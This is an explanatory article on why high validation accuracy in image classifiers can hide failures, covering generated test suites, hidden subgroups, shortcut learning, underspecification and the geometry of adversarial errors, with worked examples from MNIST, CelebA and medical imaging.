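# Test accuracy as a measure of model robustness: why a high validation score can hide failures

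## Validation accuracy, test suites and test generators

Test accuracy is the share of test inputs that a machine-learning model gets right. Developers usually measure it on labelled examples set aside before training, and it is often the headline figure for a model's quality. Software engineers also test models on inputs they choose or generate to find mistakes. The two kinds of test can give very different percentages for the same model. This matters for judging the model's robustness, which is how far it stays correct when its inputs vary in ways that should not change the answer.

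A network with high validation accuracy can still change its answer on many altered images. *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (Duan, Dwyer and Yang, 2026) tested LeNet-4, a small network that correctly classifies 99.04 percent of held-out images of handwritten digits. A program called LATTE generated altered versions of 100 images that the network had classified correctly. The network changed its answer on 2,982 of these versions, averaged over ten runs. An older program, SINVAD, produced only 322 such changes from the same originals under the same budget. Out of 10,000 generated images, the network kept its original answer on about 70 percent with LATTE and about 97 percent with SINVAD.

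The paper describes that budget inconsistently, sometimes as 10,000 images in all and sometimes as 10,000 for each original, so the two percentages depend on which reading is used. In a less ambiguous companion experiment, LATTE generated 10,000 digits, and LeNet-4 disagreed with a related network, LeNet-5 (98.67 percent on held-out digits), on 2,756 of them. If each image has one correct label, at least one network is wrong in every disagreement. Together they then made at least 2,756 errors, so at least one of them has an error rate of nearly 14 percent or more on these images, compared with roughly 1 percent on ordinary ones.

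### Classifiers, data and oracles

An image classifier takes the pixel values of an image and outputs one score for each class. In most networks, a final step called softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, and the class with the highest number is the prediction. A digit classifier, which has ten classes, may give an image 0.55 for "4" and 0.40 for "9", or it may give 0.99 for "4". The prediction is "4" in both cases, so both count the same toward accuracy. An ordinary classifier also has no way to decline to answer. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, give the example of an animal classifier that returns the name of an animal when it is shown a car.

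Before training a network, developers split their labelled data into three parts. They fit the network's weights on the training data, compare versions of the network on the validation data, and keep the test data for a final estimate of accuracy. They separate the parts because a network can score well on its training images by memorising them, and developers who choose the version with the best validation score tend to pick one that happens to suit the validation images. Many projects make only two parts, and the held-out part may then be called either validation data or test data.

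Much of the research on generated tests uses MNIST, a data set of 70,000 grey images of handwritten digits in ten classes. Each image is 28 by 28 pixels, with brightness values from 0 to 255. The standard split uses 60,000 images for training and holds out 10,000. Every digit is centred on a black background, which makes the task easy, and Riccio and Tonella note that researchers like to try out new testing tools on MNIST for that reason. This uniformity also makes the held-out images look very much like the training images. The data set covers only a tiny part of the input space, since 784 pixels with 256 levels each allow about 10<sup>1888</sup> different images. The classifier outputs a digit for every one of these images, although hardly any of them look like a digit.

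A test generator is a program that produces new inputs from this space, usually to find ones that the model gets wrong. Most generators start from a seed, an input with a known label that the model classifies correctly. Some change the seed's pixels directly. LATTE and SINVAD instead shift the seed's position in a latent space, a compact numerical space in which a generative model represents images, and then turn the result back into pixels. The generated inputs form a test suite, though a tester can also assemble one by hand.

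New images arrive without labels, so the tester needs an oracle, a rule that decides whether the model's output counts as a failure. Riccio and Tonella explain that testers usually change the seed only slightly and assume that its label still holds. Duan and colleagues count a failure whenever the prediction changes or, with two networks, whenever the predictions differ. They treat a changed prediction as a sign that the network's decision is unstable, not as a definite error. In *RBT4DNN*, Mozumder, Toledo and colleagues (2025) instead derive the oracle from a written requirement, such as that the classifier must output "3" if the image shows a very thick 3. With such rules, people don't have to label thousands of images, but some reported failures may be images that no person would read as the intended digit.

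### Accuracy depends on where the inputs come from

The survey *Machine Learning Testing* (2019) defines accuracy, under the name "correctness", as a probability. Write *h*(*x*) for the class that the model predicts for input *x*, *c*(*x*) for the right class, and *D* for the distribution from which inputs come, that is, for how likely each input is to turn up. Then

$$A_D(h) = \Pr_{x \sim D}\,[\,h(x) = c(x)\,]$$

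Accuracy depends on the data distribution as much as on the model, so describing a model as "99 percent accurate" is incomplete without specifying the distribution on which its accuracy was measured.

In the survey's definition *D* is the distribution of future data. Nobody has future data, so developers draw a sample of *m* labelled inputs and take the share of right answers:

$$\hat{A}_D(h) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}[\,h(x_i) = c(x_i)\,]$$

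The symbol 𝟙 equals 1 when the prediction is right and 0 when it is wrong. LeNet-4's accuracy of 99.04 percent on the 10,000 held-out MNIST images means it made 96 errors. If those images are a random sample from their source, the 95 percent margin of error is about 0.2 percentage points, so sampling error cannot explain a score of 70 percent on the generated images.

This happens because the generated images come from a different distribution, *Q*, defined by picking a seed at random and running LATTE on it. Accuracy on the suite estimates *A<sub>Q</sub>*(*h*), accuracy on held-out data estimates *A<sub>D</sub>*(*h*), and the formula implies no relation between the two. A network can therefore be right on 99 percent of held-out images and 70 percent of generated ones. Refuting the 99.04 percent figure would require collecting new digits the way MNIST's were collected and finding many more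 than one error in a hundred.

Suites also differ from held-out data in that *Q* may depend on the model. SINVAD uses feedback from the network under test to steer towards images on which its decision is about to flip, so a second network would face different images, and the two scores would not be directly comparable. Another difference is that the oracle stands in for *c*(*x*), so any wrong labels it assigns introduce errors into the suite score.

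Accuracy is uninformative for some suites because the tester keeps only the failures. Riccio and Tonella collected 100 misclassified digits from each of five generators to study the quality of the images. A classifier's accuracy on such a suite is zero by construction. In *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024), the search for each seed stops at the first misclassified image. The informative measure there is the failure rate per seed, which is the share of seeds for which the search found at least one failure. Their digit classifier had an accuracy of 99.46 percent. One of their generators found a misclassified image for all 99 usable seeds when its initial steps were large, and for 4 of the 99 when those steps were a tenth of that size.

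The failure rate per input, by contrast, is the share of all generated images that fail. The two rates can differ widely even within one experiment. Mzoughi, Haj Yahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Assessing Deep Learning Test Input Generators*, ran the generator DeepHunter against LeNet-5 and found at least one failure for 71.4 percent of the seeds, while 38.24 percent of the generated images failed. The first figure measures how often a search that gets several tries succeeds at least once, so someone who reads only that figure may wrongly conclude that the network fails most of the time.

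Users care about a third distribution, the inputs that the model receives in deployment. Mozumder and colleagues argue that both training and testing should target this distribution. Held-out data approximate it only as well as the original collection did. Even when the approximation is good, accuracy is an average, so it can hide failures on groups of inputs too rare to affect it much. A generated suite may resemble the deployment distribution even less, because its makers designed it to be hard.

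### Robustness needs a stated set of variations

Researchers do not agree on what robustness means. The survey *A.I. Robustness* (2022) calls it "ill-defined" and finds that the sub-fields of machine learning approach it from different viewpoints. It identifies two main branches, one concerned with deliberate attacks and the other with natural changes in the input. *Machine Learning Testing* quotes an older software engineering definition from an IEEE glossary, which covers correct functioning under "invalid inputs or stressful environmental conditions". Testers of image classifiers, however, mostly try to keep invalid inputs out of the count.

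The same survey turns the idea into a number by subtracting the correctness of a system after some perturbation from its correctness before:

$$r = A_{\text{before}} - A_{\text{after}}$$

A smaller *r* means a more robust system. LeNet-4 classified all the seed images correctly, so *A*<sub>before</sub> is 1. If the seeds' labels still hold for the altered images, and if the counts are per 10,000, *r* is about 0.30 under LATTE's alterations and about 0.03 under SINVAD's. Both values come from the same network and the same seeds, so a number for LeNet-4's robustness is meaningful only if the alterations are specified.

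A stricter definition builds them in. A model is locally robust at an input *x* if it gives the same prediction for every input *x′* within a chosen distance δ of *x*:

$$\|x - x'\|_p \le \delta \;\Rightarrow\; h(x') = h(x)$$

The letter *p* specifies the distance measure, for instance the number of pixels that changed (*p* = 0) or the largest change in any one pixel (*p* = ∞). The claim covers every image within the distance, so a single counterexample refutes it, and passing a suite of a million images does not prove it.

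Accuracy is still needed under either definition. A program that answers "7" to every image is perfectly robust by both, since no alteration changes its answer, but it is right on only about a tenth of the digits. Reporting only the accuracy after the change can also mislead. *Rethinking Robustness in Machine Learning* objects that most evaluations measure robustness through ordinary performance figures such as accuracy, and that this practice lacks a theoretical justification. The objection has some force even without any theory, because a model that scores 90 percent on altered images could have scored 99 percent on the originals, or 91.

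Not every generated test is a test of robustness. In *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026) distinguish robustness testing from generalisation testing. Robustness testing applies changes that keep an input's meaning, such as adding slight noise to a handwritten 5. Generalisation testing looks for new valid inputs, such as a 5 in a style of handwriting that the data set lacks. They count boundary testing as a form of generalisation testing. It searches for inputs to which the classifier gives nearly equal scores for two classes.

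If a classifier labels a 5 correctly but fails when slight noise is added, the noise must have caused the failure. A 5 in new handwriting has no original to compare it with, so someone has to confirm that the image really is a 5. If it is, the failure points to a gap in what the classifier learned. Confirming the label is harder in boundary testing, because an image that the classifier scores as half 4 and half 9 may look that way to people too.

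In practice the distinction is not always clear, and it depends less on the program than on how safely the tester can assume that the label stayed the same. Mozumder and colleagues class their rule about very thick 3s as a robustness requirement, because thickness should not affect the label, but their program draws the thick 3s from a text description and uses no seed. LATTE starts from seeds but moves them towards images of other digits.

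### Which name means which score

The field's terms are easy to confuse. Duan and colleagues use "test accuracy" for the score on held-out data, such as LeNet-4's 99.04 percent. Mozumder and colleagues likewise report a "test accuracy" of 99.49 percent for their digit classifier, but their "test suite" is a set of generated images, so a reader could easily mistake the 99.49 percent for the score on the suite. Maryam and colleagues report their 99.46 percent in a table headed "training accuracy". *Machine Learning Testing* reserves "test data" for the data used to validate a model's behaviour and uses "test input" for anything a tester might feed in, but few papers follow this usage.

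From here on, validation accuracy means the share of correct answers on labelled data held out from training but drawn from the same source as the training data, even if a paper calls that data the test set. Suite accuracy means the share of inputs in a test suite that the model passes, whatever oracle defines a pass. "Test accuracy" appears on its own only in discussions of a paper's wording.

An input is valid if people recognise it as belonging to the task, for instance as a handwritten digit. This sense of "valid" is unrelated to validation data. An input is label-preserving if people still assign it to the class of its seed. A true failure is a misclassified input that is both valid and label-preserving.

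## How a model above 99 percent can still have many failures

Overall accuracy is a weighted average. Split the data into groups that do not overlap, and write *w<sub>g</sub>* for the share of the data in group *g* and *A<sub>g</sub>* for the model's accuracy within that group. Then

$$A = \sum_g w_g\,A_g$$

Suppose one group, perhaps sevens written with a bar through the stem, makes up 0.5 percent of the data, and a classifier gets 40 percent of that group and 99.5 percent of everything else right. Its overall accuracy is 0.005 × 0.40 + 0.995 × 0.995, or 99.2 percent. Testing it on the barred sevens alone would reveal the 60 percent error rate.

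On 10,000 validation images, this classifier makes about 80 errors, including about 30 on the 50 barred sevens. Fixing all of those barred-seven errors would raise overall accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points.

High overall accuracy does limit the error rate in large groups. If 0.8 percent of all answers are wrong, a group that makes up a tenth of the data can have an error rate of at most 8 percent, even if it contains every error. But the classifier could get every member of a group wrong if that group makes up less than 0.8 percent of the data.

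In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, to tell blond from dark hair in CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. The network was right on 94.8 percent of the held-out portraits overall, but on only 41.1 percent in the worst of four groups defined by hair colour and gender. The smallest group, blond men, made up 1,387 of the 162,770 training portraits. Accuracy on the training portraits was 99.9 percent even in the worst group, but it did not carry over to new portraits.

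Training a second network to reduce the error of whichever group was doing worst, with a strong penalty on large weights, raised accuracy in the worst group to 86.7 percent and lowered overall accuracy to 93.5 percent. A developer who chose between the two networks by overall validation accuracy would have kept the first, which failed on most of its worst group.

High worst-group accuracy can mislead in the same way, because it is also an average. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) found that the worst-group accuracy of one of the several training methods it compared fell by about 34.7 percent when the make-up of the minority group changed.

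Reporting accuracy for each group can reveal these failures, but the figures are imprecise for small groups. A score of 40 percent on 50 images has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026), which covers surveys that a model answers in place of people, warns that thirty human respondents in a subgroup are too few to support a strong claim in either direction.

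### What 10,000 images can miss

A validation score can be precise and still leave out whole kinds of input. If a model scores 99.5 percent on a random sample of 10,000 images, the 95 percent margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.995 \times 0.005}{10{,}000}} \approx 0.0014$$

or 0.14 percentage points. That is the uncertainty about average accuracy on the distribution that supplied the images. Now take a kind of input that turns up once in 10,000 images. The chance that the sample contains none of them is (1 − 1/10,000)<sup>10,000</sup>, which is close to 1/*e*, or 37 percent. If the sample does contain some, there will usually be one or two, far too few to measure the model's accuracy on them.

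Deployment is often much larger than validation. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) gives the probability that a rare kind of input is missing from an evaluation set of size *m* and then appears at least once among *N* inputs in use. If the kind has frequency ε, this probability is

$$(1-\varepsilon)^m\,\bigl[1-(1-\varepsilon)^N\bigr] \approx e^{-m\varepsilon}\,\bigl(1-e^{-N\varepsilon}\bigr)$$

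With *m* = 10,000, ε = 1/10,000 and a million inputs in use, the second factor is almost 1, so the answer is again 37 percent. The model would receive about a hundred such inputs, and its developers would have no test result for any of them. The mismatch between test size and use is larger for language models. According to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day.

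Even a perfect test score only puts an upper limit on a model's likely failure rate. If a model fails at rate *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this equal to 5 percent and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. Getting no errors on 10,000 images therefore shows, with 95 percent confidence, that the failure rate is below about 0.03 percent, or 1 in 3,300. Showing that failures are rarer than one in a million would take three million labelled images with no errors. The bound applies only to the mixture of images that the tester sampled. If 50 of the images are barred sevens and the model gets them all right, its failure rate on them could still be almost 6 percent.

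Testers can make up for the shortage of rare feature combinations by creating them deliberately, as in tests built from written requirements. They can then see how the model performs on those inputs, but they need other data to find out how often the inputs occur.

### How near the closest error lies

The distance from a seed to the nearest error matters for a generator that alters the seed. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) relates this distance to the error rate under random noise, which is easier to measure.

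Suppose we add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel of a correctly classified image, and people would still give the noisy image the same label. Suppose also that the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat, as it is for a linear model, and lies at distance *d* from the original image.

Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can carry the image across it. That part is a single Gaussian number with standard deviation σ, whichever way the boundary faces, and the prediction becomes wrong when the number exceeds *d*. Write Φ(*t*) for the probability that a standard Gaussian number is below *t*, and μ for the error rate in noise. Then

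$$\mu = \Phi(-d/\sigma), \qquad \text{so} \qquad d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

For an error rate of 1 percent, Φ<sup>−1</sup>(0.01) is about −2.33, so the nearest error is 2.3σ away. The squared length of the noise is the sum of *n* squared pixel changes that average σ² each, so its typical length is σ√*n*, or 28σ for an MNIST image with 784 pixels. The network gets 99 out of 100 images right at a distance of 28σ, even though there is an error at a twelfth of that distance.

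The high dimension explains the difference. Random noise is spread over 784 directions and moves the image only about σ along the direction to the boundary, whereas a search can put the whole change into that direction. If the boundary is 5σ away, random noise crosses it about once in 3.5 million tries. A search can reach it with a change less than a fifth as long as typical noise.

If the tester shrinks the noise until its typical length equals the distance to the nearest error, the chance that it crosses a flat boundary drops below 1 in 10<sup>170</sup>. *A combination of noise and bilateral filters* (2026) argues instead that the region of errors near an image must be very small, because otherwise a few random samples would land in it.

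#### How search finds the direction

A search can find the right direction because the class scores change before the prediction does. If a small change lowers the score for "4" from 0.99 to 0.80, the prediction is still "4", but the image has moved towards the boundary. A generator can keep such changes and add to them. With access to the network's weights, it can also use the gradient to find the direction in which the correct class's score falls fastest. A tester who samples at random and records only whether each prediction is right does not use this information.

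Finding an error does not show how common such errors are. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018) estimates their frequency with multi-level splitting. The tester uses the model's scores to define a number that rises as an input gets closer to failure, then sets a series of levels for that number. Inputs that pass one level become the starting points for sampling the next, and the tester estimates the share that passes each level. Multiplying these shares gives an estimate of the overall failure probability. A probability of one in a billion, far too small to estimate by ordinary sampling, could be split into nine steps with a probability of one in ten each.

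#### Curved boundaries

The boundaries of neural networks are not flat, so Ford and colleagues tested the formula on networks trained on the photo datasets CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each test image, they found the noise level that gave a 1 percent error rate, then used a gradient search to look for the nearest error. For most images, the results were close to the formula's prediction. For one ImageNet picture of a panda, noise with a typical length of 31.4 made the network output "miniature poodle" 0.1 percent of the time. The formula predicts that the nearest "miniature poodle" error is at a distance of 0.246, and the search found one at 0.189. A search that accepted any wrong class found an error at 0.024.

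They also use a theorem that holds for boundaries of any shape, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. Let μ, the probability that a noisy image is an error, be below one half. The theorem states that a noisy image lies within distance *r* of some error with probability at least

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(\mu) + \frac{r}{\sigma}\right)$$

Let *r* be the median distance from a noisy image to the nearest error. The probability of being within *r* is then one half, so the expression above is at most one half, which requires Φ<sup>−1</sup>(μ) + *r*/σ ≤ 0. The median distance is therefore at most −σΦ<sup>−1</sup>(μ), the same distance as before. A flat boundary reaches this limit exactly, and no other shape gives a larger median distance. If a network is wrong on 1 percent of noisy images, at least half of the noisy images lie within 2.3σ of an error, however the network was trained.

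The theorem applies to the noisy images, not the original image. A curved boundary could in principle keep errors far from the original. For example, if errors occurred only outside a sphere around a digit, the nearest one could be almost 30σ away and the error rate in noise would still be 1 percent. Ford and colleagues found by measurement that errors lie close to clean images, but this need not hold for every network.

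One exception is an MNIST digit classifier trained to resist small worst-case changes to its input images. It withstood such changes better than an ordinary network, but in Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3 its accuracy was 78.2 percent, compared with 96.9 percent for the ordinary network.

Results for the ordinary digit network in that comparison also show that the direction of the noise can matter more than its size. The network scored 99.2 percent on clean digits and 96.9 percent on noisy ones. Ford and colleagues then kept only the part of the noise along the 100 directions in which digits vary most. This cut the typical length of the noise from about 8.4 to 3, but accuracy fell to 63.3 percent. Some of the drop may not reflect a weakness in the network, because changes along those directions can also alter which digit a person sees.

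#### Different kinds of error

A search for errors can find different kinds of errors from those on held-out data. *When adversarial examples are excusable* (Kindermans and Staats, 2022) compared the two kinds on an artificial visual task where the true boundary between the classes was known. When training approximated unlimited data, the held-out errors lay mostly near the true boundary, on images that people also find harder. The search found errors almost everywhere, and many were obvious mistakes. When the search was restricted to images that the task could produce, 90 percent of its errors disappeared, and the rest resembled the held-out errors. Much of a test suite's failure count can therefore depend on whether its generator can produce images outside the natural range.

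Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, offer a geometric explanation for why a search can find errors near almost any image. They studied a network that classified 94.78 percent of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, though an attack could find an error near every one of them. Starting from random noise, they altered the pixels until the network assigned a chosen class with more than 90 percent confidence. Over many repetitions, the resulting images varied in about 3,060 of 3,072 possible directions. Real photographs of a class varied in about 10 by the same measure.

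A region that extends in almost every direction comes close to almost every point. In a simplified model with ellipsoids, the average squared distance from a random point to the region fell from about 500 to about 50 as the region's dimension rose from low to the full 3,072. Across 18 networks, lower-dimensional class regions correlated with greater distances to those regions and better resistance to attack. This does not prove that shrinking the regions would remove the errors.

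### Shortcuts

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its average error on the training data. Many decision rules can do this, and some of them have little to do with the task. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues call such a rule a shortcut if it works on standard held-out data but fails under more demanding conditions.

"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" gives a simple example using pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. A small three-layer network easily classified new pictures with the same layout. When the positions no longer matched the classes, it did no better than random guessing, which is 50 percent for two equally common classes. The network had learned to classify the shapes by their position instead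 of their appearance.

Shape, position and the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) all separate the two classes in the training pictures. They separate the held-out pictures equally well, so one cannot tell from validation accuracy which rule the network uses. The network's design also matters, because a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image, could not have used this shortcut.

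The same thing happens with real data. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia classifier that did well on X-rays from the hospitals in its training data but surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, and used that hospital's pneumonia rate to help make its predictions. They explain that once a network has found a simple cue that works, the usual training objective does little to make it learn more.

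Later work has disputed one of their main examples, that image networks recognise objects mainly by texture. Many researchers believed this in 2020 because networks tended to label a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin as an elephant. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object that these pictures also had the texture across the background, which gave texture an unfair advantage over shape.

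They removed one cue at a time instead. ResNet-50 kept 80 percent of its original accuracy when they smoothed away texture, but only 28 percent when they cut each image into small patches and shuffled them, which destroys local shape. On the shuffled images, people kept 76 percent, and a ResNet-50 trained with a more modern recipe kept 62 percent. The ResNet-50 with the older training did depend heavily on a narrow cue, but that cue was local shape rather than texture, and better training reduced the dependence.

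Larger data sets have not solved the problem. *Invisible Shortcuts* (2026) reviews evidence that networks tend to rely on simple cues even when more informative ones are present. It also finds shortcut features in large general-purpose data sets that can interfere with the models trained on them.

### Networks with equal scores

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) found in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that networks trained in the same way often fail in different ways, so the data alone does not determine which rule a network learns. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many different models that do equally well on held-out data. Validation accuracy can't be used to choose between these models, so arbitrary details of training determine how the chosen one behaves on other data.

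Researchers trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet 50 times, changing only the random seed, which fixes the random choices in training. Validation accuracy averaged 75.9 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, accuracy averaged 19.7 percent, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. The researchers found no clear correlation between a network's validation accuracy and its accuracy on the altered images.

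All 50 networks shared most of the fall in accuracy from 75.9 to 19.7 percent, so underspecification explains only the spread around the lower figure. The spread also depended on how the images were altered, and was only 0.3 points for brightened images. But even on the ordinary validation images, where their accuracy was nearly identical, two of these networks gave different answers 16 percent of the time.

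Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, report a much larger spread for handwritten digits. They trained ten small networks on MNIST with different random seeds, and accuracy averaged 99.47 percent with a standard deviation of 0.06 points. For 100 images per network, they then used a verification program to try to prove that no change of up to 0.007 in each pixel value could alter the prediction. The proof succeeded for 54.3 percent of the images on average, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points between networks. The best and worst networks were 83 points apart.

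The size of this spread depends partly on the choice of 0.007 as the limit. The average share of proved images fell from 81.6 percent at a limit of 0.006 to 22.3 percent at 0.008, so networks with modest differences in the changes they tolerate can get very different scores at 0.007. The program also stopped after five minutes per image, and a missing proof does not mean that an error exists. The differences between the networks were consistent, though. When Le and Cao split the 100 digits in half, the networks' scores on the two halves correlated at 0.96 or higher.

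These results make small improvements hard to interpret. Le and Cao looked at 11 papers that report gains in proven robustness, none of which gives a confidence interval. The largest gain was 9.85 points, well within the variation they had seen between random seeds on MNIST. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) likewise calculates that medical imaging studies need more evidence to claim that one model beats another when they allow for this variation.

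### Hidden subgroups

A developer can compute accuracy for barred sevens only if someone has marked which sevens have bars. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) studied what happens when such subgroups are not marked. Medical labels are often coarse, so one label can cover several conditions that look different and carry different risks, which the researchers call hidden stratification.

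One example is a network that detects hip fractures in X-rays. It had an AUC of 0.994, which means that a randomly chosen fracture image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal image 99.4 percent of the time. It detected 98.1 percent of all fractures. But when a radiologist sorted the 643 fractures into types, the detection rate for the 38 subtle ones was 90.0 percent. Subtle fractures were therefore about 4 of the 12 that the network missed, although they made up only 6 percent of all fractures.

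A second example combines a hidden subgroup with a shortcut. A network for detecting collapsed lungs in chest X-rays had an AUC of 0.87. A radiologist who reviewed its mistakes noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. The AUC was 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for patients without one, whose untreated condition can be life-threatening. The overall figure mostly reflected treated patients because 80 percent of the collapsed lungs in the test data already had a drain.

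Relabeling data takes a specialist a lot of time, so researchers have since tried to automate the search for such groups. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) trained a network to detect enlarged hearts in chest X-rays. It was right on 87 percent of 22,281 held-out images but found only 47 percent of the enlarged hearts. Roughly 15 percent of the images showed an enlarged heart, so a program that always answered "not enlarged" would have scored about 85 percent.

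Accuracy ranged from 80 to 94 percent across groups of images defined by recorded information such as age, race and camera angle. An algorithm then formed 15 groups from the network's predictions and from image features computed by a separate model. Accuracy in these groups ranged from 61 to 92 percent.

Part of the wider range comes from the method, since the predictions helped to define the groups. In the group with the lowest accuracy, the network predicted "enlarged" for almost every image and was correct for 61 percent of them. AUC gives a fairer comparison because it does not depend on how common the condition is. It ranged from 0.67 to 0.89 in the discovered groups and from 0.82 to 0.88 in the recorded ones, but only the lowest value differed significantly from the rest of the data.

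The algorithm also does not show what the members of a group have in common. Bissoto and colleagues could link many of the groups to recorded features such as camera angle or medical devices. Two other groups had similar recorded features, but the network detected 39 percent of the enlarged hearts in one and 15 percent in the other, and nothing in the records explained the difference.

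## Generators that alter existing images

Held-out data contain only images that someone collected. The simplest way to get more is to change a collected image, and the permitted changes determine which failures a search can find. DeepXplore, DLFuzz, DeepFault, DeepHunter and AdvGAN change the pixels directly. DeepJanus and DeepHyperion instead edit a line drawing of a digit and turn the edited drawing back into pixels.

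### Following the gradient

*DeepXplore* (2017) tests several networks that do the same task (three at a time in its experiments). It starts with an unlabelled seed image that all the networks assign to the same class. It then picks one network at random and alters the image to lower that network's confidence in the class while maintaining the others' confidence.

It also tries to activate neurons that have not been active yet. A neuron is one of the small computing units that make up a network, and it is active when its output exceeds a chosen threshold. A suite's neuron coverage is the share of neurons that at least one of its images activates.

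Write *F<sub>k</sub>*(*x*)[*c*] for the confidence of network *k* in class *c*, *j* for the network picked at random, and *f<sub>n</sub>*(*x*) for the output of an inactive neuron *n*. DeepXplore maximises

$$\sum_{k \neq j} F_k(x)[c] \;-\; \lambda_1 F_j(x)[c] \;+\; \lambda_2 f_n(x)$$

where λ<sub>1</sub> and λ<sub>2</sub> set the weight of the last two terms. The gradient of this sum gives the direction in which to change each pixel, and the program takes repeated steps that way. It finishes with a seed when the networks disagree, and it ends the run when neuron coverage reaches a level that the tester has set.

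Unrestricted steps along the gradient could produce pictures that no camera would take, so DeepXplore restricts each step. The lighting rule changes every pixel by the same amount. The occlusion rule changes only the pixels inside one small rectangle. The blackout rule darkens several tiny patches, as dirt on a lens would. The lighting rule can change only an image's brightness, so it can never turn an upright 7 into a slanted one. DeepXplore also misses any mistake that all the networks share, because it records an image only when they disagree.

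*DLFuzz* (Guo, Jiang and colleagues, 2018) removed the need for several networks. It compares a single network's predictions on the original image and the altered one. If both images show the same thing but the predictions differ, at least one prediction is wrong.

DLFuzz alters an image using the gradient to raise the network's confidence in the four most likely other classes, lower its confidence in the original class, and increase the outputs of ten chosen neurons. It takes three gradient steps per image by default, or fewer if the predicted class changes sooner. If an altered image raises coverage enough and stays close to the original, DLFuzz adds it to a queue to alter it further. The search ends when the queue is empty.

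DLFuzz keeps an altered image in its queue only if its distance from the original is below 0.02, which should make the change invisible. The failures it reports are not held to this limit, and for one digit network their average distance from the original was 0.28. Even so, DLFuzz in practice cannot shift or rotate a digit, because moving a white stroke by a few pixels completely changes many pixel values. It also misses an error when the network gives the altered image the same wrong label as the seed.

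*DeepFault* (2019) uses gradients to push neurons that seem to cause errors. It borrows the idea from debugging, where programmers look for lines of code that run more often in failed tests than in successful ones. The program first runs the network on labelled images and counts how often each hidden neuron is active when the answer is right and when it is wrong. One of its three scoring formulas, called Tarantula, is

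$$\text{suspiciousness} = \frac{r_{\text{wrong}}}{r_{\text{wrong}} + r_{\text{right}}}$$

Here *r*<sub>wrong</sub> is the share of misclassified images on which the neuron is active, and *r*<sub>right</sub> is the same share for correctly classified images. A neuron active on 80 percent of the misclassified images and 25 percent of the correctly classified ones scores 0.76, while a neuron active on the same share of each group scores 0.5.

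DeepFault then takes correctly classified images and changes each pixel in the direction that, on average, increases the outputs of the most suspicious neurons. For digits, it used between one and ten neurons. No pixel may change by more than 10 percent of its range. DeepFault makes one new image from each original in a single step, whether or not the network fails on it, so it misses any failure that takes more than one step to reach.

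The ranking does carry some information. On one digit network, accuracy fell to 26 percent when DeepFault pushed the neuron with the highest Tarantula score, compared with 59 percent when it pushed random neurons. But DeepFault needs the network's mistakes to compute the ranking, and it computes a separate ranking for each class. The digit networks in its experiments were right on 95 to 97 percent of test images. A network like LeNet-4, which made 96 mistakes on the held-out digits, would provide only about ten per class.

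### Random changes and trained generators

*DeepHunter* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2018) adapts fuzzing, a method that feeds a program randomly altered inputs and keeps those that make it run new code. The generator takes a batch of correctly classified images and randomly applies changes in contrast, brightness, blur, noise, position, scale, shear or rotation. It records the images that the network now gets wrong. The others form a new batch, which the generator keeps for further changes if the batch raises coverage. Coverage therefore determines which images are changed again, but the generator doesn't use gradients or any other means to steer images towards an error. Each run in the experiments lasted 24 hours.

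DeepHunter allows only one geometric change per image, such as a rotation, because several in a row are likely to make the image meaningless. It can change contrast, brightness, blur and noise repeatedly within a limit. The result passes if only a few pixels have changed, by any amount, or if many have changed but none by much. DeepHunter measures these changes against the seed image after any geometric change, so small steps cannot add up to a large one. It therefore cannot both rotate and shift a digit, and none of its eight operations redraws a stroke.

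AdvGAN, which Xiao, Li and colleagues (2018) describe in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks*, trains a neural network to do the altering. This generator network receives an image *x* and outputs a change *G*(*x*), which the program adds to *x*. Training minimises

$$L = L_{\text{adv}} + \alpha L_{\text{GAN}} + \beta L_{\text{hinge}}$$

The first term is small when the classifier being tested assigns the altered image to a wrong class chosen in advance. The second comes from a discriminator, another network trained to distinguish altered images from real ones, and is small when the discriminator classifies the altered image as real. The third penalises changes above a set size. The constants α and β weight the last two terms.

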